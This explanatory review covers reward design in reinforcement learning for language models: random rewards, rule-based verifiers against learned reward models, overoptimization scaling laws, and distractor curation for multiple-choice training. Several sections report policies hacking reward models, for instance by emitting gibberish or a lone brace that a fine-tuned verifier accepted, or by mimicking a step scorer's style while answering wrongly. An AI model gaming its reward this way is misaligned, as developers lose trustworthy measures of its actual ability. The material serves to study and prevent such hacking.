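Accuracy can rise even when the reward carries no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Shao and colleagues also report gains of at least 15 to 20 points from several other uninformative or incorrect rewards. Random rewards have J = 0, so the theory predicts no systematic gain, and Rad and colleagues found a gain of only 0.6 points on code. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from another developer, improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

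Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping. Suppose clipping limits changes to 20% in either direction. Once a token's probability has risen by 20%, positive advantages stop raising it, but negative ones can still lower it. Once it has fallen by 20%, only positive advantages can still change it. A token with probability 0.9 can fall by 20% but can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1. Clipping therefore limits how far its probability falls but never how far it rises. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but this imbalance can gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code. If that habit usually leads to correct answers, strengthening it raises accuracy.

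Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Wu and colleagues, who gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. On a new test that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. These results are strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen, but they don't explain how a random reward would bring out memorized answers.

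A rival explanation focuses on how well the model already suits the task. According to Gupta and Joshi, Chen and colleagues calculated that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal and found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports gains from random rewards on two kinds of logic task that suited the models, and concludes that this fit, "rather than contamination alone", determines how well a model withstands bad rewards. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. They have not settled which explanation is right, and all the explanations could be partly true.

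Another problem is how papers measure a model's starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardized evaluations of the same models, and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt, which requires no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by Shao and colleagues' team, reports that changing only the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, close to the 21.4-point gain from random rewards.

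The same doubt applies to the results of Lv and colleagues. Their Qwen2.5-7B started at about 5% on MATH-500, but *Mirage or Method?* gives 40.8% for the same model before training. Much of the rise from 5% to above 70% probably came from the model learning to finish its responses and put the answer where the program could find it. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to", counting up to 40 of them. The model reached 70.21% before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of room for an answer.

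A gain after training is therefore not enough to show that the reward was good. A new reward that lifts Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 20 points on MATH-500 has done no better than random rewards did. The margin over a random reward in the same setup is more informative. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding correct answers beat random rewards by 7.7 points. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting results for random rewards and format rewards, using more than one model family, and testing on questions published after the model's training data ends. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

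### Sharpening or new ability

If random rewards can improve a model, the improvement must come from what the model could already do. Some researchers extend this to RLVR in general and argue that it only *sharpens* a model, making its existing good responses more frequent without adding new ones. A reward can reinforce only responses that the policy has produced, so if the policy never answers a question correctly, there is no correct response to reinforce. Mroueh's proof that GRPO raises the success rate above the reference model's assumes a starting rate above zero. In Rad and colleagues' model, a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

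Their model also predicts a loss of variety. If several methods lead to the correct answer, the one most likely at the start eventually takes all the probability, because the verifier rewards them all equally and GRPO favors what is already common.

Researchers test the claim with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, a model might answer one test question correctly 50% of the time and another 5% of the time before training, then 90% and 0% of the time after. Its average pass@1 would rise from 27.5% to 45%, but its average pass@64 would fall from about 98% to 50%, because it could no longer solve the second question. A rise in single-attempt accuracy, such as R1-Zero's on AIME, could reflect either this kind of change or new ability.

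Rad and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, as evidence that RLVR mainly raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1), while the share solved within many attempts (pass@k) could shrink. Pass@k is useful only when correct answers are hard to guess. Sixteen blind guesses at a four-option question include the correct letter 99% of the time, so multiple-choice tests can provide almost no evidence in this dispute.

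The theoretical argument has two weaknesses. A language model gives almost every possible response a nonzero probability, so the barrier in practice is the number of samples needed to find a correct one. Rad and colleagues' model also treats each question separately, whereas a real policy uses the same parameters for all of them, so practice on questions it sometimes solves can teach it a step it needs for one it has never solved. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) builds on a related idea and reports that models can learn from hard reasoning problems by training on reformulated versions of them.

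Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Zhu and Kang found that training with clean answer keys increased the number of problems a model could solve within several attempts, while training with wrong keys lowered that number, even below the untrained model's. Errors in the training data might therefore explain some of the shrinkage that others have seen. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy's own majority answer replaced the key. Across three models, the policy lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. This is a clear case of sharpening, but the reward came from the model's own answers, so it could hardly have had any other effect.

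Random noise in an external reward can lower pass@1 without lowering pass@16. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the rewards in 40% of groups, the best pass@1 was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% without noise, but pass@16 was the same in both runs. The model could still find the solutions but produced them less reliably.

RLVR can do more than sharpen, since Zhu and Kang's clean runs extended what the model could solve. Much of the measured gain from RLVR may still be sharpening, especially where a random reward or a better prompt produces most of the same gain. Sharpening can be useful, because most users ask a question once and need the first answer to be right.

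## Automatic checks compared with learned reward models

Random mistakes by a verifier mostly slow training down. A reward model's mistakes tend to follow patterns, such as overrating padded answers, and each update pushes the policy further towards whatever the reward model overrates. Many developers therefore prefer a rule-based verifier wherever the task allows one. It costs less, and they expect it to be more accurate, more reliable over a long run and harder to hack. The evidence for these expectations is strongest on hacking and weakest on accuracy.

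### How optimization spoils a learned score

A reward model learns from a limited sample of responses, and its scores match people's preferences fairly well on similar ones. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more common, including some that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. This moves the policy's responses away from the original sample, so the reward model has to extrapolate and its errors grow, while training continues to reinforce the errors that raise the score.

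Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish this extrapolation from ordinary noise. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. A response that scores one point higher is then half a point better on average, so this kind of noise never makes quality fall as the score rises. Extrapolation can make quality fall. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments.

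Measuring the effect with human judges would have required an enormous number of judgments, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a policy against each one. During this optimization, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, which represented true quality, rose at first and later fell.

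For reinforcement learning, true quality fitted the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where d measures how far the policy π has moved from the initial policy π_init. The constant α describes the gain from optimization, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. Quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the policy is no better than it was before training. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and were higher.

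Two common remedies helped little. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy worked like stopping training early and did not improve quality at a given distance from that policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. A larger policy started with higher quality, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 era. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of preference comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the gain over the starting policy cannot exceed roughly

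$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is greater than ln(pM), moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it very slowly. With p set to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 41%.

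Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, smaller models of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain followed the square root of the logarithm, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, though a plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest model. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the formula still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

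A reward model with frozen parameters is as fixed as a rule-based check, because the same text gets the same score at step 10,000 of training as at step 1. The two differ in how often that score is right. A program that compares a final number with 77 does not depend on the rest of the text resembling earlier examples, so a final answer of 77 is still correct if the policy changes its style or triples the length of its reasoning.

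### Labels, computing and retraining

Developers can counter the drift by collecting new preferences on the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a run into k rounds, each with new comparisons and a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the final quality if α and β stay the same.

Developers have to write and check a question's answer key only once. The key can then score every response the policy gives to that question without being renewed. R1's helpfulness reward model, by contrast, was trained on 66,000 preference pairs, which took at least 264,000 separate judgments to label. R1's safety reward model needed 106,000 responses labeled safe or unsafe.

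*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the helpfulness reward model had the same architecture as R1, with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Scoring a response therefore meant running a second network as large as the policy, whereas a rule takes up no memory on the graphics processors. Verma describes a rule's score as instant and nearly free, which is true of comparing two letters but not of every rule. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, notes that rule-based scoring, which includes running code, tends to be slow. DeepSeek hid the delay by running these checks while other parts of the system were working.

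Rules also have a drawback on hard questions, where every response may score 0 and so provide no training signal. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters initially earned no reward on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH and 82.9% of those in a harder set. After one pass of training, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%. A learned reward model can provide some signal in these cases by ranking the failed attempts. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) tries to combine the benefits of both methods by tying a reward model's finer scores to the result of a rule.

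### Accuracy

Whether rules are more accurate depends on which kind of error matters. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based verifiers on responses from a strong open reasoning model in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They measured *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and its judgments closely matched those of two people on 1,000 examples.

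| Verifier | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics | Precision, general science | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 100% | 78–92% | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 100% | 86–95% | 100% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 99–100% | 88–95% | 98% | 47% |

The ranges cover four sets of mathematics problems. The rules rejected the correct answer 45°, for example, where the key was π/4. Gupta and Joshi took their figures for rule-based checkers from this study, which first appeared as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, so the two sets of figures are a single piece of evidence.

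Huang and colleagues then tested whether the rejected answers mattered in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with Math-Verify as the only verifier, and to 57.3% when a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model rechecked every answer that Math-Verify had rejected. This hybrid verifier added 25.7% to the training time. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so luck could explain part of the 2.3-point difference.

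The difference was larger on general science, where the rules miss more. Training with Math-Verify raised the model's score on GPQA's multiple-choice questions from 36.4% to 41.4%, and a hybrid with another verifier model raised it to 45.0%. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the training answers are hard to check. In a comparison that included rule-based checking, *CoSineVerifier* (2025) reports that training with its model-based verifier gave gains of 1.7% to 6.6% on AIME 2024 and 1.8% to 6.0% on AIME 2025.

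Rules are therefore not the most accurate option when a language model can also consult the answer key. But all these model-based verifiers received the key, whereas a reward model usually has to judge without one. Gupta and Joshi found that AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its Youden index is about 0.59, compared with about 0.90 for the rule-based checker that Cai and colleagues tested. The two tests used different data, and the wrong answers given to AceMath were artificial, so this is only weak support for the claim that rules are more accurate than reward models.

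A judge or verifier's accuracy before training also predicts the result only roughly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training with model judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But xVerify, a verifier that classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, added only 0.8 points when used as the reward.

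### Stability over long runs

The best-known evidence that rule-based rewards withstand more training than learned ones comes from DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers did not use learned rewards for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. They also wanted to avoid the added complexity and the computation needed for retraining. They trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps.

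In training the finished R1, the developers used learned, preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. They had found that more steps with these rewards might lead to reward hacking. They also took precautions in how they built and applied the reward models. To make the reward model less likely to favor longer responses, they kept the preferred and rejected responses in its training data at similar lengths. They also had the helpfulness model score only the final summary shown to the user, not the reasoning before it.

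The *Nature* supplement shows a run with the helpfulness reward model in which the reward rose over roughly 700 steps while the policy's single-attempt score on programming contest problems from Codeforces fell. The plotted scores lie between about 28% and 36%.

This curve is limited evidence because it comes from one run, without a matching run on a rule-based reward. The reward model was also trained to judge helpfulness on prompts that did not call for reasoning, so it never measured programming skill. The policy could have become more helpful in conversation while getting worse at code. The run shows that a rising helpfulness reward does not reliably indicate better reasoning, but it does not establish that the reward had stopped measuring helpfulness.

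Rules can also become less accurate during training, though more slowly. Huang and colleagues found that rules had lower recall on responses from stronger models, partly because those models solve harder questions whose answers are difficult to match. A rule may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves. These false negatives weaken the training signal but don't reward wrong answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, longer training did not close the gap between the rule and the hybrid.

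Learned scorers can lose accuracy in a more harmful direction. Gupta and Joshi cite a step-scoring model, trained in advance, that became less accurate as reinforcement learning proceeded. In another study, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one, though this result did not involve reinforcement learning. None of these studies ran a rule and a reward model side by side for thousands of steps, so the claim that rules are more stable rests mainly on the overoptimization curve and DeepSeek's experience.

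### Resistance to hacking

Huang and colleagues ran a more direct test when they tried to improve their hybrid verifier by fine-tuning its language model on about 20,000 examples of answer checking. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the model's average recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

The researchers then trained the same policy using the hybrid of Math-Verify and the fine-tuned model. Near step 450, the reward suddenly rose, but GPT-4o, which judged the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, rated them steeply worse. The policy had learned to reply with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. Math-Verify correctly rejected these replies, but the hybrid then passed them to the fine-tuned model, which accepted them. The run eventually collapsed, and even its best checkpoint averaged only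 55.6%, compared with 55.0% for training with Math-Verify alone.

The same verifier failed on two other datasets. On a second set of mathematics problems, its reward diverged from GPT-4o's judgment at about step 400, and the policy finished at 55.5%, compared with 58.7% when trained with the rule. On general science, the two diverged at around step 200, and the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA, slightly below its score before training.

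The original version of the verifier, before fine-tuning, caused no such trouble in training. But in a separate test with deliberately bad answers, it accepted 23.6% of those that consisted of empty symbols, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this flaw. The absence of hacking in a training run may therefore reflect the policy's limits as much as the verifier's reliability.

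The type of model matters too. Both versions were generative, meaning they wrote out some reasoning before giving a verdict. The 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify used in this study gives its verdict directly, and it accepted only 0.2% of the empty symbols. In a training run of about 550 steps, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% for the best checkpoint trained on the rule alone. A learned component can therefore work, at least when it has an answer key and a rule makes the first check.

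Agrawal and colleagues removed both of those supports. They used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and multiplied the step scores to get one reward for the whole response. They compared this reward with Math-Verify in separate training runs on the same mathematics problems.

| Test | 1.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, step scorer | 7B model, rule | 7B model, step scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
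| GSM8K | 71.11% | 31.16% | 92.33% | 92.00% |
| MATH-500 | 39.80% | 14.20% | 61.67% | 61.00% |
| AMC | 15.10% | 3.61% | 42.17% | 40.96% |

The small model scored 71.11% when trained with the rule and 31.16% when trained with the step scorer. The 40-point gap is between two separately trained models, not a drop in one model's score.

The researchers also graded the responses with another step scorer, Math-Shepherd. The policy trained on the first scorer averaged 0.51 from that scorer but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, and 1.7% of its answers were correct. It had learned to write in the structured, step-by-step style that the first scorer rewarded, often while making a basic mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result from another study, in which 43% of a policy's reward gain from a step scorer disappeared when its responses were rephrased.

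The best counter-evidence comes from the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters. When trained on the step scorer, it came within 1.3 points of its rule-trained counterpart on all three tests in the table, and within 0.4 on GSM8K. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size makes little difference to overoptimization. The choice of scorer also mattered. The small model scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when Math-Shepherd supplied the reward, compared with 14.2% with the first scorer. A reward model can therefore come close to a rule on mathematics, but a developer cannot tell in advance which combination of policy and scorer will do so.

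The comparison supports the claim that rules are harder to hack than learned reward models on questions with short answers, although policies can also hack a rule that tests only part of the task. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from models with at most 7 billion parameters.

A learned scorer can also work alongside a rule if the rule takes priority. Agrawal and colleagues trained the small model again, using the step scorer only for questions on which every sampled response had failed. Its score on GSM8K returned to 71.00%. Their full method, which also gives separate credit to each step, raised the score to 72.10%, a point above training with the rule alone. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the model scored 27.71% with the full method and 15.10% with the rule alone.

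## Guessing and elimination in multiple-choice and yes/no questions

A program that compares option letters is hard to fool with gibberish, but it cannot distinguish knowledge from luck. A policy that picks a letter at random on the four-option train question earns the full reward one time in four. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, use the term *spurious reward* for a reward that a response earns with the correct answer but flawed reasoning, which includes guessing. (Shao and colleagues used the same phrase more loosely, for rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness.)

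Suppose that 40% of a policy's responses reason validly and reach the correct answer, while the other 60% guess evenly among the options. On a yes/no question half of the guesses succeed, so 30% of all responses earn a spurious reward and 40% earn a deserved one. Spurious rewards are then 30/70 of the total, or 43%. More options make luck rarer:

| Options | Spurious share of all rewards | J | Push towards valid reasoning |
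|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 0.50 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 27% | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.90 | 1.81 |

In the third column, the target is valid reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a false positive. With n options, the false-positive rate is then 1/n and Youden's index J is 1 − 1/n. The last column gives the average difference in GRPO's advantage between a valid response and a guess. A verifier that recognized valid reasoning would produce a difference of 2.04.

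Because J is positive for any number of options, blind guessing slows learning without reversing it. It does the most harm on questions the policy cannot yet solve. If all eight responses to a question are guesses, a perfect judge of reasoning would give them all 0, and the group would leave the model unchanged. But when only the answers are checked, a group with both lucky and unlucky guesses pushes the model in a random direction. This happens in more than 99% of all-guess groups on yes/no questions, 90% on questions with four options and 57% on questions with ten.

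Unlike blind guessing, elimination can improve with practice. A policy can learn which options look wrong without working out which one is right, and as it gets better at this, the false-positive rate rises and J falls. Even the length of an option can be a clue. *OmniReasoner* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about long videos, describes a question-writing prompt that keeps all four options within 10–15% of the same length and forbids the correct one from being the longest or the shortest. A second language model then tries to answer from the text alone, and the developers discard questions that it solves with high confidence. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) similarly notes that a model may have found a shortcut if it beats random guessing when it sees only the options.

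Elimination can be good reasoning, as when a doctor uses a patient's symptoms to rule out three of four possible diagnoses. But outside an exam, nobody gives the doctor those four options, so a policy that learns only to reject implausible options gains little it can use elsewhere.

### Separating guessing from preference

Guo and colleagues model the chance that a response with flawed reasoning still picks the correct option as

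$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{flawed reasoning}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where λ is the weight of blind guessing. The term s describes how strongly the policy prefers the correct option to the *distractors* (the wrong options) even though its reasoning is flawed. Weak distractors raise s because they are easy to reject.

For example, with λ = 0.5, s = 0.6 and four options, the chance is 0.30 + 0.125, or 42.5%. Using ten options lowers it to 35%. Keeping four options but making the distractors tempting enough to reduce s to 0.2 lowers it to 22.5%. With these numbers, more tempting distractors help more than additional ones.

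Real models do not behave like blind guessers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, sampled five answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 10,178 four-option questions from MedQA, a dataset drawn from the US medical licensing exam. All five answers were wrong on 43% of the questions, compared with the 24% expected from blind guessing. Llama therefore seems to have preferred particular wrong options, although answers in an unreadable format would also have counted as wrong.

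### Training with two to ten options

To test the effect of the number of options, Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and set aside 1,413 for testing. They removed distractors at random to make versions with two, four, six and eight options, which gave them five versions including the original. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B separately on each version and tested every trained model on all five. They chose Qwen2 over the newer Qwen2.5 because they suspected that Qwen2.5 had already been trained on test questions.

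| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Llama, average of five tests | Qwen, 2-option test | Qwen, 10-option test | Qwen, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27% | 52.44% | 63.06% | 77.61% | 46.66% | 58.86% |
| 4 | 79.95% | 56.19% | 65.46% | 72.15% | 48.57% | 59.20% |
| 6 | 79.57% | 57.87% | 66.06% | 71.17% | 49.68% | 59.08% |
| 8 | 76.76% | 58.17% | 65.89% | 67.68% | 48.37% | 57.22% |
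| 10 | 76.98% | 58.61% | 65.78% | 68.68% | 50.07% | 58.75% |

On average, ten-option training beat two-option training by 2.7 points for Llama and not at all for Qwen. If guessing were the main problem, the advantage should have been clearer. A mismatch in the number of options between training and testing had a larger effect. Compared with two-option training, ten-option training lowered Qwen's score by 8.9 points on two-option questions and raised it by 3.4 points on ten-option questions.

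Guo and colleagues suggest that the policy overfits to the number of choices. Some of this overfitting may be only a habit of choosing certain letters, and a drop in score for that reason is not evidence of worse reasoning. After two-option training, in which C to J were never correct, both models chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, although the researchers had spread the correct answers evenly over all ten letters.

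If a developer doesn't know how many options the model will face, training with too many is better than training with too few. Two-option training raised the larger Qwen2.5-14B from 81.88% to 86.13% on two-option questions, but only from 62.63% to 62.92% on ten-option questions. Ten-option training raised the two-option score to 83.79% and the ten-option score to 67.94%. An equal mixture of all five versions also worked well for the smaller models, averaging 66.02% for Llama, almost the same as the best single version.

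Language models can also supply missing options. Guo and colleagues cut the training questions to two options, then had a model write eight new distractors for each. When each model wrote its own distractors, Llama's score on the ten-option test rose from 52.44% to 56.12%, and Qwen's rose from 46.66% to 50.71%. Qwen matched its result from training with the original ten options, but Llama remained 2.5 points short. Distractors written by GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, were no more useful.

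### Strong and weak distractors

Guo and colleagues next held the number of options at two and varied the strength of the single distractor. They measured a distractor's strength by sampling eight responses per question and computing the share of wrong responses that chose it. They then trained the models on questions that kept the weakest distractor, the strongest or a random one, and tested them on ten-option questions.

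| Distractor kept in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Strongest | 53.22% | 46.98% |

A blind guess succeeds half the time in all three cases, so the formula's guessing term cannot explain the differences. Llama scored 3.1 points lower with weak distractors than with random ones, and Qwen scored 6.8 points lower. Strong distractors added less than a point, which is too little to trust on 1,413 questions. The experiment therefore gives good evidence for removing weak distractors but little for searching for the strongest ones.

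With weak distractors, the policy soon answered many questions correctly in every sample, so GRPO had no reward differences to train on. The policy's responses also became shorter. A distractor's strength also depends on the model being trained. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was used to estimate strength, training with the strongest distractors gave 51.13% for Llama and 46.41% for Qwen, slightly worse than training with randomly chosen distractors.

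### Rewriting the wrong options

These results led Guo and colleagues to develop *iterative distractor curation*, which revises the distractors in up to seven rounds while keeping the question and the correct answer unchanged. The model to be trained first answers the question several times, and the method removes any distractor that the model never picks. Another model writes replacements, which are kept only if the first model picks them at least once. Once all the places are filled, each later round tries to replace the weakest distractor with a stronger one. The method selects the set with the largest number of effective distractors and, if sets tie, the one with the lowest success rate.

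In these trials, the model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, so the method looks for options that the model gets wrong when it answers immediately. The method added about an hour and a half to training runs of 18 to 20 hours. Guo and colleagues applied it to about 10,000 MedQA questions and compared it with several ways of removing the options. The scores are averages over five medical tests.

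| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Ordinary RLVR on the original questions | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options removed from every question | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Questions rewritten by a model as short-answer questions | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Curated distractors | 42.62% | 51.90% |

Guo and colleagues emphasize that curation gained 3.23 and 3.27 points over the untrained models. Ordinary RLVR is the fairer comparison, and curation beat it by 1.73 points for Qwen and 2.45 for Llama. Curation also beat the best conversion by about a point or more, except for Llama on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, where all three conversions beat curation.

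A repeat with three random seeds confirms the scores for curated distractors (42.55% and 51.83%) but not the gain over ordinary RLVR, because its scores for ordinary RLVR (39.33% and 48.59%) almost exactly match those of the untrained models in the main results. In a test on law questions, again with three seeds, Qwen2.5-14B scored 68.32% with ordinary RLVR and 71.05% with curation, a difference of roughly three questions on a test set of only about 100.

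In the paper's worked example, about a heart murmur, the model initially answered the question correctly every time. Curation then introduced three supposedly stronger distractors, but they are word for word the original three. Either the example contains an editing mistake or the measured strength of an option depends heavily on chance in sampling.

A tempting distractor may also be a correct answer. In 35,000 rounds of generation for 5,000 questions, 652 of the proposed distractors meant the same as the answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". A model judge removed these, but it was instructed to reject a distractor only if its meaning was completely identical to the answer's. An option that a specialist could defend as equally good might pass, and the verifier would then reject a correct answer whenever the policy chose that option.

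Guo and colleagues also measured spurious rewards directly, using DeepSeek-V3.1 to judge whether the reasoning behind each answer was valid and having people check its judgments. On MMLU-Pro, the spurious rate fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten. On MedQA, curation lowered it from 26.0% to 11.0%. Part of each fall is probably due to harder questions, which reduce rewards of every kind. If blind guessing had been the only source of spurious rewards, the MMLU-Pro rate should have fallen to about 4.8% with ten options, so roughly half of the remaining 9.5% needs another explanation, such as elimination.

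### Keeping, converting or dropping the questions

Developers have disagreed about whether to use multiple-choice questions. According to Guo and colleagues, the teams behind two Chinese reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5, discarded or converted them. ByteDance's own report, *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), describes turning them into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions to rule out guessing. This brings back the problem of comparing free text with an answer key, for which ByteDance used a language model as the verifier. On 456 cases chosen because this verifier handled them unreliably, it was right 82.7% of the time. A second version that reasoned before giving its verdict reached 99.3% but used considerably more computation.

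In Nvidia's *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) removed the options from existing multiple-choice questions and discarded those that made no sense without them, such as "Which of the following ways we can file taxes?" They kept free-answer questions only if the reference answer had at most ten words, so that a rule could still check the responses. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.66% on seven tests after training on a mixture of formats, and 56.87% when all the options were removed from the training questions. More than half of that gain came from two mathematics tests, one of which appears to have only 40 questions, so the gain is weak evidence that guessing had been holding the model back.

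When Akter and colleagues kept the options, the form of the answer mattered about as much. A model that had to write only the letter averaged 54.50%, compared with 53.30% for one that also had to copy the option's text. The rule required an exact match, so copying the text gave the model more ways to choose the right option and still receive no reward.

Training only on MMLU's multiple-choice questions lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 48.30% to 22.00%. The multiple-choice format alone cannot explain this drop, because training only on a different multiple-choice set, which Nvidia had generated with language models, raised the score from 48.30% to 54.20%.

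The best case for using the questions unchanged comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B on 19,178 medical multiple-choice questions with only a right-or-wrong reward. The resulting model, AlphaMed, rose from 58.72% to 76.19% on MedQA and from 13.02% to 22.14% on MedXpertQA, a much harder set that it had not trained on. It also beat a model of the same size trained with a learned reward model and worked solutions from GPT-4o. AlphaMed began to write its reasoning in numbered steps, although the reward depended only on the answer letter.

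Guo and colleagues started from the same Llama model as AlphaMed and reached 66.14% on MedQA with curated distractors, ten points below AlphaMed's score. Extra data doesn't fully explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues report a 15.5-point gain on MedQA from a pilot run with only 1,200 questions. Other parts of the training setup evidently mattered more than the distractors, and nobody has tested whether curation would still help in AlphaMed's stronger setup.

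Other medical projects had more trouble. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter base model that went through a stage of giving the answer first, with shorter reasoning. It still scored about 8 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on questions unlike those in its training data. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports that the answers to complex medical problems can often be guessed when the problems are multiple-choice.

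### Evidence on yes/no questions

Yes/no questions are the easiest to guess, but few experiments have tested them separately. The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' pilot runs, which compared 1,200 questions from each of three sources. One was PubMedQA's training set, made up of yes/no questions that a program generated from research abstracts. The others were MedQA and MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams.

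Before training, Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 50.8% on six medical tests that were mostly multiple-choice. Training on PubMedQA's yes/no questions raised the average to 55.71%, a smaller gain than from training on MedMCQA (57.41%) or MedQA (58.96%). The reward in the PubMedQA run started higher than in the other runs, climbed quickly and leveled off after about 20 steps. Doubling the number of training questions raised the averages for the other two sources but left PubMedQA's at 55.58%. Adding PubMedQA to a mixture of the other two lowered the average, and Liu and colleagues left it out of AlphaMed's final training set.

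They attribute the early plateau to uninformative data, not to the yes/no format. A program wrote the questions and assigned the answers using cues such as negation, and a policy might have learned to spot the same cues. The questions were also shorter than MedQA's. The data sources differ in too many ways for the experiment to show how much of the plateau was due to having only two possible answers.

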